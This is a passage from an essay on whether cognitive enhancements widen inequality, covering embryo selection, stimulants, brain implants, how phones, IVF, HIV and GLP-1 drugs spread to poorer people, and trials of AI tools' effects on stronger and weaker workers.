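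Orchid, another American company, estimates that choosing among five embryos lowers the risk of a single chosen disease by 25% to 46%, depending on the disease. Nucleus Genomics' *Genomics Goes Public* claims reductions of more than 50% for common diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes, also with five embryos. Researchers at Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell this kind of screening, compared pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank and picked the one in each pair with the better overall health score. The median reduction in risk across 20 diseases was about 8%, and the largest was about 22%, for heart attacks. Their figures are lower partly because they chose between two siblings instead of five embryos, and partly because they tried to avoid many diseases at once.

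No trial can soon show whether embryo selection prevents heart attacks, because people born from today's embryos won't reach the usual age for them until the 2080s. By then doctors may have better ways to prevent heart attacks, which would reduce the advantage of selection.

### Prices and customers

Nucleus charged $5,999 for its embryo service when it launched in June 2025, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* reported. By November the price was $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, according to *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (roughly, "Made-to-order babies") in the Greek newspaper To Vima (2025). A customer in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* paid about $10,000. Other companies have charged more, with 2025 press reports putting Orchid's price at $2,500 per embryo and Herasight's at up to $50,000.

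A couple who can conceive without help would also have to pay for IVF, which often costs $15,000 to $20,000 a cycle in the United States, and the woman would have to go through hormone treatment and egg retrieval she doesn't otherwise need. For now, prosperous professional couples can afford this as well as billionaires, but most families can't.

Nobody publishes a reliable count of customers. Capalbo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that couples who had used Genomic Prediction's screening numbered in the low hundreds, and that a few babies had been born. Nucleus Genomics has grown quickly since then, and its *Southern California Reproductive Center Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates* (2026) mentions more than 160 clinics. But a clinic can offer a test that few patients buy. Sadeghi told reporters in late 2025 that an advertising campaign had raised sales by 1,700%, but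 he couldn't say whether any couple had used the service to choose a child. Even 10,000 selected babies a year would be about one in 360 American births.

### Where it is legal

The United States does not regulate genetic testing of embryos, so companies there may offer predictions of any trait. But the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (2025) concluded that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, because its benefits are unproven. The society's ethics opinion also opposes using it to select for nonmedical traits. Neither statement binds companies that sell directly to parents.

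Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions. Germany and France also restrict testing to serious inherited disease, with a few exceptions such as a high risk of miscarriage in Germany. Some couples get around these rules. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples were asking their clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data, which they have a right to see, and sending it to Herasight for ranking. Couples who can afford it can also have IVF in America. A national ban therefore probably does more to stop middle-income couples than rich ones.

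### Who says they would use it

*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans. It asked them to imagine that they were already having IVF and could use a free service to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. About 38% said they would probably use embryo screening and 28% gene editing, compared with 68% for a course to prepare for the college entrance exam. The researchers told some people that 10% of others used the service and the rest that 90% did. Those told 90% were more willing to use it, as one would expect if they feared that their child would fall behind.

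A later American survey measured what people approve of rather than what they would do. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents supported screening for some health conditions, but only about a third supported predicting traits unrelated to disease. Nearly all had some concern about the consequences.

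These answers are a weak guide to real demand. Meyer and colleagues asked people what they would do if the service were free and they were already having IVF, and almost nobody is in that position. But most respondents had probably never met anyone who had selected an embryo, and some who now say no might change their minds if the practice became ordinary among successful families.

### Editing embryos

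Selection can only choose among the combinations of genes in a couple's embryos. Editing could in principle add helpful variants that neither parent carries, and so exceed the limits in the selection formula. A few start-ups are working on editing embryos. One, Preventive, had raised about $30 million by late 2025 from investors including Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It says it aims to prevent inherited disease.

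Raising intelligence by editing embryos would be much harder than fixing a single faulty gene. Even the strongest common variants each change IQ by a fraction of a point, so adding 10 points would mean accurately changing dozens of them in very few cells. Researchers often don't know which variant in a stretch of DNA has the effect, because their studies pick up its neighbours too. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has a reason to think so, but I know of no serious evidence that he is wrong. Since 2015 Congress has also barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

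### Stimulants for healthy adults

Adults who want to think better now mostly have to rely on drugs developed for patients. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled trials in which healthy people who were not sleep-deprived took a single dose before cognitive tests. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, raised performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) raised it by about a fifth, with larger effects on memory and attention. Amphetamine made no reliable difference.

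The drug's effect of a fifth of a standard deviation applies to narrow laboratory tasks and disappears when the drug wears off. This makes it different from the gain from embryo selection, even though it would be a similar size on an IQ scale, at 3 points.

Results are worse on harder, more realistic problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people each of these drugs and a placebo on different days. The participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination of items that stayed within a weight limit. On the drugs they spent longer and tried more combinations, but they chose less well and did slightly worse overall. People who had been above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to improve.

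In an earlier trial with students, modafinil also helped mainly those with lower IQs. Part of this pattern may be chance, because people who do unusually well one day usually do less well on another. Chance can't fully explain the knapsack trial, though, because it alone would bring strong performers back towards the average, not below it. If the pattern is real, stimulants would slightly narrow differences in ability. They are also cheap, so a rich person would gain little advantage over a student with a prescription.

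### Brain implants

Brain implants have helped some patients far more than any pill has helped healthy people. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of motor neurone disease. Electrodes in her brain let a computer turn her attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large.

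This was an enormous improvement for her. Most people speak at about 160 words a minute, so an implant would have to be several times faster to benefit a healthy person. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, said in September 2025 that 12 people had received its implant. They had severe paralysis and used it mainly to control computers.

The closest thing to true enhancement is a memory implant. Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded each patient's patterns of brain activity during successful remembering, then played them back through the electrodes. Performance on memory tests improved by about 35%. Many of the patients already had poor memories, and nobody knows whether the method would help a healthy brain. Surgeons would need very good evidence before operating on healthy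 people to find out.

### Compared with another year of school

Embryo selection using a genetic score tested on siblings is the best supported way to buy a lasting gain in ability, although no child selected this way is old enough for the gain to be confirmed. If a couple of European ancestry used Herasight's score to choose among five embryos, and each transfer had a 50% chance of success, the average gain would be 2.5 to 3.2 IQ points. The higher figure includes a correction for errors in the test.

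Extra schooling also raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined data on more than 600,000 people. When governments changed the rules so that some children had to stay in school longer, each additional year raised IQ by about 2 points. Other methods of estimating the effect gave between 1 and 5 points. At 2 points a year, embryo selection raises IQ by roughly as much as one to one and a half more years of school, but it doesn't provide the knowledge or the qualification that school does.

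The effect on income looks smaller still. Among siblings in the UK Biobank, those with a score one standard deviation higher had family incomes about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. Choosing the best of five embryos would raise the score by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move a typical child from the 50th percentile of income to about the 53rd. If parents' and children's incomes have a correlation of 0.4, a child whose parents are at the 90th percentile can expect to end up around the 70th. That advantage, which comes from some mixture of money, genes and upbringing, is several times the gain from embryo selection.

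A small average gain in IQ looks larger when expressed as the relative chance of a very high score. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who thinks parents would be interested in a child with a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". A gain of 5 IQ points makes a child nearly three times as likely to score above 145, but the chance rises only from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. Any advantage in admissions would also come at other applicants' expense, since MIT would have no more places.

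## How fast earlier technologies reached poorer people

People who doubt that enhancement would divide rich from poor often mention mobile phones. *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014) is an exchange of letters on the subject. Joseph Ting, an Australian medical researcher, feared that people who couldn't pay for enhancements would be outdone and outlived by those who could. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that only the wealthy could afford a mobile phone 15 years earlier, and that the world now had about six billion of them. In his view, the rich buy a technology while it is expensive and works badly, and by the time it works well it is almost free.

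Kurzweil estimated that the price of information technology falls by about 50% a year. At that rate, something that costs $100,000 will cost about $100 ten years later. Handset prices fell more slowly. Motorola's first hand-held phone cost about $4,000 in 1984. MIT Technology Review's *The $20 Mobile Phone* (2005) still described a $20 handset as a hope, though at Kurzweil's rate the price would have reached $20 in under eight years. But a phone in 2005 did far more than one in 1984, so the price of a given level of performance had fallen much faster than the price of a phone.

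A stronger version of the argument is a challenge to name a powerful technology that only rich people had for decades, even though many people wanted it and firms could have sold it cheaply. Supporters of genetic enhancement have looked for examples and found few good ones. Cloning a pet has cost $50,000 to $100,000 for about 20 years, but it doesn't make the owner richer. Bloomberg terminals, the expensive data screens used by traders, are worth their price mainly to people who already manage a lot of money. Much of what only the rich can afford is other people's time, such as that of tutors and nannies, which mass production hasn't made cheap. IVF is the most worrying example, because embryo selection depends on it.

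Ting accepted the comparison with phones but expected enhancements to remain unequal in quality, even as the best and worst versions both improved. A typical buyer in sub-Saharan Africa got a phone that couldn't open a web page, while people in rich countries bought the latest iPhone. Sales figures quoted by Econlib (2011) support his point about phones. In 2010, consumers bought more than 300 million smartphones and over 1.1 billion simpler handsets, the latter mainly in poor countries.

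Even simple phones were very useful. American Heritage describes people in Africa and rural India using them, often shared or rented by the call, to check crop prices, look for work and send money. More than half of the world's people now own a smartphone, but only about a quarter of people in the poorest countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in rich countries. Kurzweil was right that nearly everyone would get something useful, but Ting's point matters more where the advantage comes from being ahead of other people.

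### IVF after almost fifty years

The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. A cycle is still expensive in the United States, and only about 2.6% of American babies born in 2023 came from IVF. In Denmark, where the public health service pays for several cycles, the share is more than twice as high.

Insurance makes a similar difference within the United States. In 1998, women in states that required full insurance coverage of IVF used it nearly three times as often as women in states with no such rule. But coverage didn't remove the difference between rich and poor. The doctors Tarun Jain and Mark Hornstein surveyed patients in Massachusetts, where insurers have had to pay since 1987, and found that they were still much richer and better educated than the state's population. Even with coverage, patients need a doctor's referral and time off work for repeated appointments. Part of the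 difference also reflects need, because women who spend longer in education tend to have children later, when they are more likely to need IVF.

### HIV drugs before and after cheap copies

Drug combinations that could keep people with HIV alive indefinitely became available in 1996. Glied and Lleras-Muney (2003), in *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation*, report that 49% of college-educated Americans with HIV used them that year, compared with 22% of those who hadn't finished high school. By 1998 the figures were 79% and 65%. If use grew steadily between those years, the less educated group reached 49% about 15 months after the college-educated group. In 1987 and 1988, treatment with AZT, an earlier and weaker drug, differed by race and by how people had caught the virus, but those differences had largely disappeared by 1990.

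Poor countries waited far longer. The combinations cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, more than most Africans with HIV would earn in a decade. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. It could do this because India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves. Today the standard treatment costs less than $50 a year.

Even after the price fell, governments and donors had to pay for tests, clinics and health workers to get the pills to people who needed them, and the United States didn't set up its large HIV programme for poor countries until 2003. Worldwide, treatment reached half of all people with HIV in about 2016, 20 years after it had reached half of college-educated Americans with the virus. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the delay, because until 2015 the World Health Organization didn't recommend immediate treatment for everyone with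 HIV. In 2024, about 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV were on treatment, but millions had already died waiting for drugs that cost very little to make.

### Weight-loss drugs

GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The best known is semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. American regulators approved it for weight loss in 2021, so these drugs show what happens in the first five years after a powerful and popular treatment goes on sale.

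HealthDay's *GLP-1 Use Hits Record High As Medicare Opens Access To Weight-Loss Drugs* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 11% of American adults were taking a GLP-1 drug to lose weight, up from 3% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *6 facts about obesity and weight loss drugs in the U.S* (2026) puts obesity at about four in ten adults. In Gallup's surveys, the obesity rate fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 36.4% in 2026, though this doesn't prove that the drugs caused the decline.

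The best data on income come from Denmark, because its records cover all 4.5 million adults without diabetes. In *Association between socioeconomic factors and semaglutide use for weight loss*, 3.6% of the richest quarter had collected semaglutide for weight loss, compared with 1.3% of the poorest quarter. Yet 26% of the poorest quarter were obese, twice the 13% among the richest. If every user were obese, about 28% of obese people in the richest quarter would have been taking the drug, and 5% in the poorest. The true figures are lower because some users were overweight but not obese, but the richest quarter was still far ahead relative to need. Danes get most health care free but pay for these drugs themselves.

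In the United States, access to GLP-1 drugs depends heavily on the reason for taking them. In a survey of 9,150 adults described in UA.News' *US adult GLP-1/GIP use rose to 12%*, 43% of those using the drugs for weight loss had no insurance cover for them, compared with about 3% of those using them for diabetes. *Prescribing Trends of Glucagon-Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists* also found that prescriptions varied more by type of insurance among patients with obesity alone than among those with diabetes. Insurers readily pay to treat an accepted disease, but many refuse to pay for anything that looks like an improvement. They would probably be even less willing to cover a drug that made healthy people cleverer than they are to cover Wegovy.

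Prices also vary widely between countries. A month of semaglutide cost about $936 in the United States, $93 in Britain and $51 in Croatia, according to *Pharmacological Privilege*, an article from late 2025. It reported that Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, offered even limited cover for obesity drugs in only 13 states.

American prices have since fallen. CBS News' *More people now use GLP-1s for weight loss* says a deal between the Trump administration and the manufacturers cut the monthly price from roughly $1,000 to between $150 and $350. Since July 2026, many older Americans have been able to get the drugs for $50 a month through a temporary Medicare programme. At $150 a month, the drug costs a full-time worker on the federal minimum wage about 12% of gross pay, down from about 80%.

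The consultancy EY-Parthenon surveyed nearly 15,000 people and found that lower prices and a pill version were attracting more low-income users to GLP-1 drugs. The number of richer users has also been rising, so this doesn't show that the gap has narrowed. *The GLP‐1–Mitochondria Axis in Metabolic Aging*, a review from August 2026, still describes use as concentrated among wealthier and better-insured people. It adds that semaglutide could be made for a fraction of its current price. Patents in India and China were due to expire in 2026, but the main American one lasts until about 2032.

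### Why gaps widen before they narrow

According to the inverse equity hypothesis in public health, richer people adopt a new health measure first, so the gap between rich and poor grows. The gap shrinks later, when nearly all the rich have the measure and the poor are still catching up. *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region* explains that the hypothesis is about programmes not designed specifically to reach the poor.

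For example, suppose use of a drug follows the same S-shaped curve among rich and poor people, with the poor ten years behind.

| Years since launch | Rich people using it | Poor people using it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 1% | 17 points |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 45 |
| 15 | 82% | 18% | 64 |
| 20 | 95% | 50% | 45 |
| 25 | 99% | 82% | 17 |
| 35 | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The delay never changes, but the gap almost quadruples in ten years and then nearly disappears. If the two groups are the same size, the gap is largest when half of the population uses the drug. Someone who measured inequality in year 15 might conclude that the drug was dividing society, but by year 35 they might see little reason for concern.

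Real data look much like this. In *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2018) used 286 surveys from 89 low- and middle-income countries to study births in hospitals and clinics. Where few births took place in these facilities, the richest fifth had moved ahead of everyone else. The gap was widest where about half did. Above about 60%, most groups had caught up and the poorest fifth had been left behind. The pattern also appears in richer countries. According to *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*, when Britain began paying family doctors to meet targets for chronic disease, patients in richer areas seem to have benefited first, and researchers believe the gap later shrank.

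The gap closes in these cases partly because use can't rise above 100%. Once every rich woman gives birth in a clinic, the rich can't get any further ahead on that measure. But they can still choose better clinics, and if an enhancement kept improving, they could choose better versions of it too.

### Why health gaps come back

Poorer Americans were still more likely to become ill than richer ones after sanitation and vaccination had reached nearly everyone. The sociologist Charles Kadushin wrongly claimed in 1964 that this gap had closed, because he thought its main causes had gone. Link and Phelan (1995) explain in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease* that new causes had replaced the old ones. For example, there was no evidence before the 1960s that poorer people smoked more, but once people knew that smoking was deadly, those with more money and education were less likely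 to start and more likely to quit.

Link and Phelan call social position a "fundamental cause" of disease because it gives people money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful connections, which help against almost any threat to health. A rich family that once used its money to escape cholera can now use it to get a heart transplant. Link and Phelan argue that the health gap between rich and poor persists because new diseases, risks, knowledge and treatments keep appearing. Without these, the gap would shrink as each existing risk was dealt with.

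The two ideas are compatible if each new treatment follows its own S-shaped curve, as *The line is drawn, the fate is cast* proposes. The gap in access to any one treatment closes, but the overall gap stays open, as in the access-lag model, because there is always a newer treatment that mostly rich people have.

*Widening of Socioeconomic Inequalities in U.S. Death Rates, 1993–2001* compares people who hadn't finished high school with those who had a college degree. Among white men, the death rate of the less educated group was 2.9 times that of the college graduates in 1993 and 4.4 times in 2001. Deaths from HIV, cancer and heart disease fell sharply among the most educated men, while the least educated made little progress or did worse. Medicine improved throughout this period, so progress and widening inequality can happen together, though these figures don't show that one caused the other.

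Glied and Lleras-Muney tried to measure how much of the health gap comes from new medicine. In their model, the quality of medicine available to a person at time t is

A = T₀ × e^(λ(t − w))

Here T₀ is the quality of the best medicine at the start, λ is how fast the best medicine improves, and w is how many years a patient is behind it. Better-educated patients have a smaller w. If medicine improves by 5% a year and one patient is a year behind while another is five years behind, the first patient's medicine is about 22% better. If progress stops, λ is zero and both get the same medicine.

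They tested this on 164,373 white Americans aged 40 or over, whom they matched to death records for the next five years. For each of 55 causes of death, they estimated how much education reduced the risk, then checked whether the effect was larger where death rates had fallen most. It was, and progress accounted for about 14% of the total effect of education. These results come from a method that gives common diseases more weight. When they instead gave more weight to the most precise estimates, the link was much smaller and could have been due to chance. They prefer the first method because the second relies mostly on rare diseases.

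That choice is reasonable, but it makes the 14% fragile. The reasoning may also be partly circular, because a disease that educated people learned to avoid would show both a large gap and progress. The cancer results help, because for cancer they could also count new drugs. In a later draft, Glied and Lleras-Muney reported larger gaps for recent progress than for older progress, as the model predicts. Even if the 14% is right, most of educated people's health advantage comes from something other than getting new treatments early.

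Money isn't the only reason some people get treatments early. Lleras-Muney and Lichtenberg found in *The Effect of Education on Medical Technology Adoption* that more educated Americans used more recently approved drugs, even after accounting for income and insurance. Intelligence may also matter. In Dutch data, educated people were less likely to die in the year after going into hospital, but *Efficiency of Health Investment* concludes that intelligence, rather than schooling, explained most of this advantage. If so, people who raised their intelligence early might also make better use of later technologies, and giving everyone else the money to buy those technologies wouldn't fully close the gap.

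### What makes a technology spread quickly

A technology reaches poorer people fastest when making another copy costs little, nobody has to do skilled work for each user, and no patent keeps rivals out. If it is still expensive even then, someone else has to pay for poorer people to get it. The table applies these conditions to the four earlier cases and to the enhancements people might buy, and its entries are judgements.

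| Technology | Cost of one more | Skilled work per user | Main obstacle for poorer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | Low | Almost none | Quality and network coverage |
| HIV drugs | Very low | Some, for life | Patents at first, then too few clinics |
| GLP-1 drugs | Low | A little | Patents and insurance rules |
| IVF | High | A great deal | Price of skilled work |
| Embryo selection | Low for the analysis, high for IVF | As much as IVF | IVF, and bans in some countries |
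| Stimulants | Very low | A little | Prescription rules |
| Brain implant | High | Surgery and long follow-up | Surgeons, and years of trials |
| Software | Almost nothing | Almost none | Access to the best version |

The need for skilled labour probably explains most of the difference between phones and IVF. An engineer who improves a phone's design improves millions of phones, while an embryologist can handle only so many embryos in a day. The same problem arose in a much poorer place, the Matlab district of Bangladesh, where a research centre ran health services alongside the government's. The centre first provided maternity care in the community, then moved it in 1996 into clinics, which richer women used more. *Does health intervention improve socioeconomic inequalities of neonatal, infant and child mortality?* suggests that this is why the gap in newborn deaths between rich and poor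 grew more there than in the area the government served. Over the same period, the gap in deaths among older children narrowed in the centre's area, so its services weren't failing the poor in general.

Embryo selection will therefore be hard to make cheap. Even if the price of ranking embryos fell from $9,000 to $100, a couple who don't otherwise need IVF would still pay $17,600, only a third less than before, because IVF costs $17,500 a cycle. If scientists learned to grow eggs from other cells, IVF would take much less skilled work. Until then, public funding is the most realistic way to reach ordinary families, and governments that already pay for IVF could add the ranking at little extra cost if they approved of it.

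Implants would probably spread even more slowly. The closest precedent is the cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people hear. American regulators first approved one in 1984, and by 2022 surgeons around the world had fitted about a million, while tens of millions of people had severe hearing loss. Robots might eventually do the surgery, which would remove the main cost, but new implants would still need years of trials.

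How quickly an enhancement pill reached poorer people would depend partly on patent and insurance rules. Pills are usually cheap to copy, so in a country that ignored the patent, the pill might reach most adults within a few years. If a country enforced the patent and didn't let insurers cover the pill for people of ordinary intelligence, it might remain a product for the well-off until the patent expired. Such rules alone can cause much of the delay. American law bars Medicare's normal drug plans from covering weight-loss drugs, so most older people who wanted them only to lose weight had to pay full price for five years, until the temporary programme began.

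Software faces the fewest obstacles because copying it costs almost nothing and using it requires no surgery. Its owner can still keep the best version private or charge a lot for the computing it needs.

*Social conditions as fundamental causes of health inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) recommends reducing income differences and using health measures that by their nature reach everyone. At least one such measure has raised intelligence. In 1924, American companies began adding iodine to table salt to prevent goitre, a swelling of the neck. Too little iodine during pregnancy also harms a baby's brain, though few people knew that then. The economists James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil estimate that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most iodine-deficient quarter of the population. They used army records rather than IQ tests, so the size of the effect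 is uncertain. The salt cost almost nothing extra, and families benefited without needing a doctor or an insurer, or knowing that it was an enhancement.

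## AI systems as an enhancement: trials and usage

AI tools are now the easiest enhancement for most people to buy. Unlike iodised salt, they require users to decide what to use them for and how far to trust the results. In most experiments, AI has helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. Outside experiments, though, the people who use it most tend to be already well paid.

### The first trials

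In 2023 the economists Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users took 40% less time, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. People who wrote badly without help improved most, so the differences between workers shrank.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a similar pattern among customer-support agents. The agents' employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more problems an hour, while highly skilled ones hardly improved. If a novice had been solving two problems an hour and a veteran three, a 34% gain for the novice would close about two-thirds of the gap. A later version of the paper, covering 5,172 agents,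 puts the average gain at 15% and finds that the best agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

The best-known exception comes from Kenya, where Otis and colleagues offered 640 small-business owners either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide. On average, the assistant made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Imas attributes this to weaker owners asking about harder and vaguer problems. The published Kenya paper doesn't support that explanation. Its evidence suggests that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

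*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that compared AI's effects on stronger and weaker workers. AI narrowed the gap between them in seven studies, on work ranging from legal tasks to taxi driving. It widened the gap in the other three, which covered investment analysis, competitive debating and businesses in Kenya.

### Newer models and coding agents

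Most early studies compared people within one occupation, who usually have similar schooling. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with very different amounts of education. In late 2025, each received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, food-delivery service or appliance shop. They had to find the cause in an attached report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use a GPT-4.1 assistant that already had the report.

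Without AI, more educated people scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than less educated people. With an AI assistant, they scored 0.14 higher, so about three-quarters of the gap disappeared. Both groups improved with the assistant, the less educated by 1.24 standard deviations and the more educated by 0.83. The more educated kept a small lead partly because they gave the assistant more detailed instructions.

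Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone questions about the same problem. Less educated people who had used AI had learned something from it, since they did slightly better than those who hadn't. But they were again 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated AI users, so the assistant had raised their performance much more than their ability.

Coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves, could have a different effect from chatbots that give advice. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) pointed out in May that existing productivity studies had all tested chatbots or tools that complete a programmer's code. In July, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reported a small trial of an agent, in which 54 computing students were asked to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses.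 Some had an agent that wrote the code, while others had a chatbot limited to short, generic examples.

Students who knew more about web programming built better games if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent, because nearly all the agent users did well. But the agent users understood their own code much less than the chatbot users did, and those who had known least beforehand understood it least. When everyone had to add new features without the agent, the agent users did only a little better, apparently because they had started with better code. An employer couldn't have told a novice from an expert by looking at the first version of the game, but would have found out once the novice had to explain it.

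AI agents don't help everyone. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) found that industrial engineers with an agent completed no more tasks and worked no faster than those without one, partly because most had little practice with agents. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* describes a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, in which sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people's estimates of what they gain from AI are probably still unreliable.

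The two largest recent reviews found moderate average benefits. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers. People with AI scored about half a standard deviation higher than people without it, enough to lift a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined 23 programming studies and found a gain of a third of a standard deviation, with smaller effects in companies than in laboratory experiments. Neither average shows whether weaker workers gained more, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more where it outperformed them on its own, which fits the early trials.

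By far the largest dataset on agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each session, rated how well the user understood the task, and judged whether the user had got what they wanted. "Verified" success also required hard evidence, such as software passing its tests.

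| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Users needed to understand the problem, but most didn't need to be programmers. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who has never programmed can do well if she knows exactly which rules the code must follow and notices when it breaks one.

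We can't tell from these figures who gained most, because nobody measured how the same people would have done without Claude. A novice who succeeds 15% of the time might never have succeeded without it. Claude may also have classified some sessions as expert because they went smoothly. The early pattern has held on short, clear tasks that AI does well, but nobody has yet run a large trial comparing how novices and experts do with agents on long projects. The newer trials are also a little out of date, since both the Argentine adults and the computing students used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

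### Why the same tool can narrow or widen a gap

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, offers a simple explanation for the mixed results. AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its answers are reliably good, but widens them when users have to decide which answers to accept.

In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 improved the work of the weaker half by 43% and the stronger half by 17% on tasks it could do well, as Cruces and colleagues report. On a task beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer, because they trusted a mistake that GPT-4 stated confidently.

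Schools may not reward the judgement needed to catch such mistakes. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without AI. Neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the AI, throwing out the bad ones and checking the rest. Those who were poor at this gained little, and some may have done worse than they would have without AI. If that holds more widely, some people with weak qualifications could overtake today's professionals, at least while AI still makes mistakes that a user can catch.

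The effect can also reverse as AI improves. In Benzell and Myers's model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers hand over a task once the AI is better at it than they are. Suppose there are two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of the two skill levels:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

The weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and the stronger has 9 at both. The AI can do only the first task.

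| AI's skill at task 1 | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

At first only the weaker worker uses the AI, so the gap shrinks. Once the AI is better than both workers, both use it, and the stronger one benefits more from each improvement because she is better at the task that remains. By the last row the absolute gap is wider than it was without AI, but the weaker worker now produces two-thirds of the stronger one's output instead of less than half.

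The opposite can happen when workers are good at different things. Suppose the stronger worker has a skill of 4 at writing and 25 at engineering, and the weaker one has 9 at writing and 4 at engineering. Their outputs are 10 and 6. An AI with a writing skill of 9 raises the stronger worker's output to 15 and leaves the weaker worker's at 6, so the gap grows from 4 to 9. Even if a trial in 2026 correctly measures who gains from the AI it tested, different workers may therefore gain from the next one.

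### Who uses AI

At work, people mostly decide for themselves whether to use AI, or wait for their employer to decide. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose Danish records showed no clear effect of chatbots on pay, also surveyed 18,000 workers about their use of ChatGPT. According to Imas, they found that users earned more than non-users even before ChatGPT existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it for work. Workers were also 0.6 points less likely to use it for each extra year of experience, or about 12 points less likely for 20 extra years.

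Part of the difference between men and women in AI use may come from attitudes. Among 595 business students in Norway, men were 25% more likely to use AI heavily, and the gap was widest for women with the best results. Women were more likely to consider using AI cheating. Once the researchers accounted for such views, the gap disappeared.

Employers can widen or narrow these gaps. In a survey by Boston Consulting Group, managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. Where leaders supported it, 82% of employees used it regularly, compared with 41% elsewhere. These numbers are only a rough guide, because companies that support AI may differ in other ways and the consultancy sells advice on adopting it. Buying the software isn't enough to get everyone using it. At 500 firms that had bought AI coding tools, only about half of the engineers had begun to use them 18 months later.

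Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. The executives described AI use in their firms as widespread but shallow, and expected the largest gains in finance and highly skilled services, which already pay well. According to Imas's summary of the survey, AI raised productivity in those industries by about 0.8% in 2025, twice as much as in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

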